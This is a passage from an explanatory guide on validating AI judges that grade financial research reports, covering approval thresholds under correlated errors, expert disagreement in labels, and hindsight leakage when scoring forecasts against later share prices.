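In this example, three judges each review 700 good reports and 300 bad ones, and each approves 90% of the good and 30% of the bad. The counts below are invented and include some errors that the judges share. The last three columns give the total penalty when a wrong rejection counts as 1 unit and a wrong approval counts as half a unit, 1 unit or 5 units.

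| Approvals required | Bad reports approved | Good reports rejected | Cost at 0.5 | Cost at 1 | Cost at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 150 | 14 | 89 | 164 | 764 |
| Two | 84 | 56 | 98 | 140 | 476 |
| Three | 36 | 140 | 158 | 176 | 320 |

A majority vote is best when a wrong approval and a wrong rejection do equal harm. Once a wrong approval does more than 1.75 times as much harm as a wrong rejection, the firm should require all three judges to approve. If a rejection only means that an analyst takes another look, the ratio is probably well above 1.75 for research that goes to clients, and below it for internal notes that someone will check anyway.

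The judges' shared errors affect which voting rule the firm should use. If the firm had assumed that the judges err independently, it would have expected a majority vote to approve 65 bad reports instead of 84, and it would have kept majority voting until a wrong approval cost three times as much as a wrong rejection.

In Li and Hai's tests, majority voting had an average loss of 60.25 on their scale. Choosing the threshold based on the loss from each kind of mistake, while assuming independent errors, reduced the average to 52.50. Accounting for the measured correlations reduced it to 50.77 and changed the chosen threshold in 41% of cases. Most of the improvement therefore came from considering the loss from each kind of mistake, which doesn't require elaborate statistics. The rest may be hard for a small firm to obtain, because Li and Hai estimated the correlations from about 200 labelled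 items per task, and the firm's audit contains only about 30 bad reports.

### When experts legitimately differ

All of these calculations treat the experts' verdict as the one correct label. That suits operating profit, but not the claim that the margin pressure is temporary, because even a single analyst may find either answer defensible.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when a form forces an expert who finds both answers reasonable to choose one. Suppose ten experts say whether the filing supports "temporary". Four think only "yes" is reasonable, two think only "no" is, and four think both are. If the last four all tick "yes", the vote is 8 to 2 for "yes". If they all tick "no", it is 6 to 4 for "no". Scored against the majority, a judge that answers "yes" is right in the first case and wrong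 in the second, even though the experts' views are the same in both.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* proposes letting experts mark every answer they consider reasonable. The firm would then record both that eight of the ten accept "yes" and that six accept "no". It can still make a decision, for example by passing any claim that at least half of the experts find reasonable, but the cut-off is a policy choice. The final version of the paper covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. Judges chosen by forced-choice labels performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen by the fuller ratings.

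To capture the range of expert views, more than one expert needs to review at least some of the reports. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, collecting three ratings per item instead of one improved the choice of judge more than any other change tested. When the form had an option for "both are reasonable", one rating per item worked as well as three without it. The firm might add that option and have experts review 70 reports once and ten reports three times, which keeps the total at 100 reviews. The estimate of the pass rate would then be slightly less precise because it would be based on 80 reports.

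Dropping disputed items before validating a judge makes it look better than it is. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), a study of chat replies with five human labels each, a yes-or-no judge matched the most common label on 93% of items where all five people agreed, 80% where three or four did, and 75.5% where only two did. Only a quarter of the items had full agreement. A firm should report results separately for each level of agreement, because the disputed claims are often the ones a client is paying for.

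### Forecasts and hindsight

Later share prices seem to offer a check that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. The quick way to use them is to compare them with a model's forecast from an old filing, but the model may already have read about what happened next.

Suppose a model has no forecasting skill but remembers how the shares of 30% of the companies performed. It gets those right and half of the others, so it scores 65%. Several such models would also agree, correctly, whenever they remembered the same outcome. Such a test could make consensus look like good evidence about the future when the models had only read the same news.

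Kong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration*, describe how information from after the forecast date can reach a model through training or search. Models sometimes have information about events after the training cutoff their developers state, so testing only on later months is not a complete safeguard. Limiting a search to pages published before the forecast date can also fail, because publishers edit pages without changing the date and search engines rank old pages partly by what became important afterwards. One study that Kong and colleagues cite restricted a search to documents from before 2020 and still found results shaped by the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. They recommend using archived copies that show what each source contained on the forecast date.

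Hindsight can also distort the grading. If a judge has information that the example company's margins recovered, it may rate "the pressure on margins is temporary" as well argued, even though the memo gives no reason for it. Experts can make the same error. The firm should therefore have both grade the reasoning before the outcome is known, and should not change those grades afterwards.

The choice of companies can also introduce hindsight. If the firm scores its forecasts after a year and leaves out companies that have gone bankrupt or left the exchange, it may drop many of its worst forecasts. Of the 164 papers on language models in finance that Kong and colleagues reviewed, 44 mentioned the problem of future information and only two mentioned the problem of leaving out such companies.

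The cleanest test is to record forecasts now and wait for the outcomes. Each record needs the date, the model version, the benchmark and the horizon, and the firm must keep every company on the list until the end. This is slow, and the firm may have replaced the model by the time a 12-month forecast comes due. Shares also tend to rise and fall together, so 1,000 forecasts made in the same month amount to far fewer than 1,000 separate tests.
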